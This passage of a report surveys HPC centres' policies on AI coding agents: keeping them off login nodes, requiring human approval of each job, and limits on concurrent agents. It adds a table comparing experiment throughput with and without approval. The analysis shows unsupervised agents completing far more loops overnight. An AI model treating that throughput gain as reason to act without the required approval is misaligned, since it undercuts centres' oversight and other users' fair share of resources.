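NERSC lets users start an agent on a login node if it does only light work there. TACC (2026) requires all AI-assisted work to run on compute nodes, and ALCF's *AI Guidance* recommends the same. CSCS's *Using coding agents on Alps* asks users to keep agents off login nodes and warns against overloading the scheduler with many small jobs. For Isambard-AI, BriCS's *Using AI agents with Isambard* advises users to keep the agent on their own computer.

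Running an agent on a compute node uses up the allocation even while the agent is reading results, but it can remove the wait in the queue between experiments. In the ten-minute test above, a person who held a node throughout would leave it idle for 75% of the session, compared with 23% for an agent. Interactive sessions therefore use the hardware more efficiently when an agent does the work.

Several centres want a person to approve each step. *Using Agentic Coding Assistants*, from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), tells users not to let agents run commands automatically. Its sample instructions require the agent to show the user each job before submitting it, and forbid rapid polling. BriCS asks users to review an agent's suggested commands and run them themselves. NERSC's *Getting started with Claude Code on Perlmutter* recommends manual approval and says the centre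 has begun deploying system-wide safeguards. LUMI's *AI agent guide* advises against running more than one agent and warns that stricter rules may follow.

Harvard's FASRC tells users to monitor their agents and limit the number on login nodes, and may introduce automatic controls if agents disrupt other people's work. According to FASRC's *Cluster Computing*, the policy dates from 8 July 2026, one day after the study's logs begin. Some universities are much stricter. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* prohibits agents from submitting jobs independently and bans autonomous iterative workflows.

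Approval protects an allocation from a runaway agent, but it also ties the experiment loop to working hours. The earlier three-month example, with two-hour runs on eight GPUs, gives an idea of the cost if an agent needs three minutes between runs:

| Who submits the jobs | Loops with a 15-minute wait | Loops with a 12-hour wait |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher without an agent | 252 | 63 |
| Agent, with approval during working hours | 315 | 63 |
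| Agent alone, day and night | 939 | 153 |

The first two rows include a run left overnight. With a 12-hour wait, an agent that needs approval completes no more loops than a researcher working alone, because each result arrives after the working day ends. An unsupervised agent completes more than twice as many, almost entirely by working at night and at weekends. With the short wait, it would use up the example's 3,024 GPU-hour award in 18 days.
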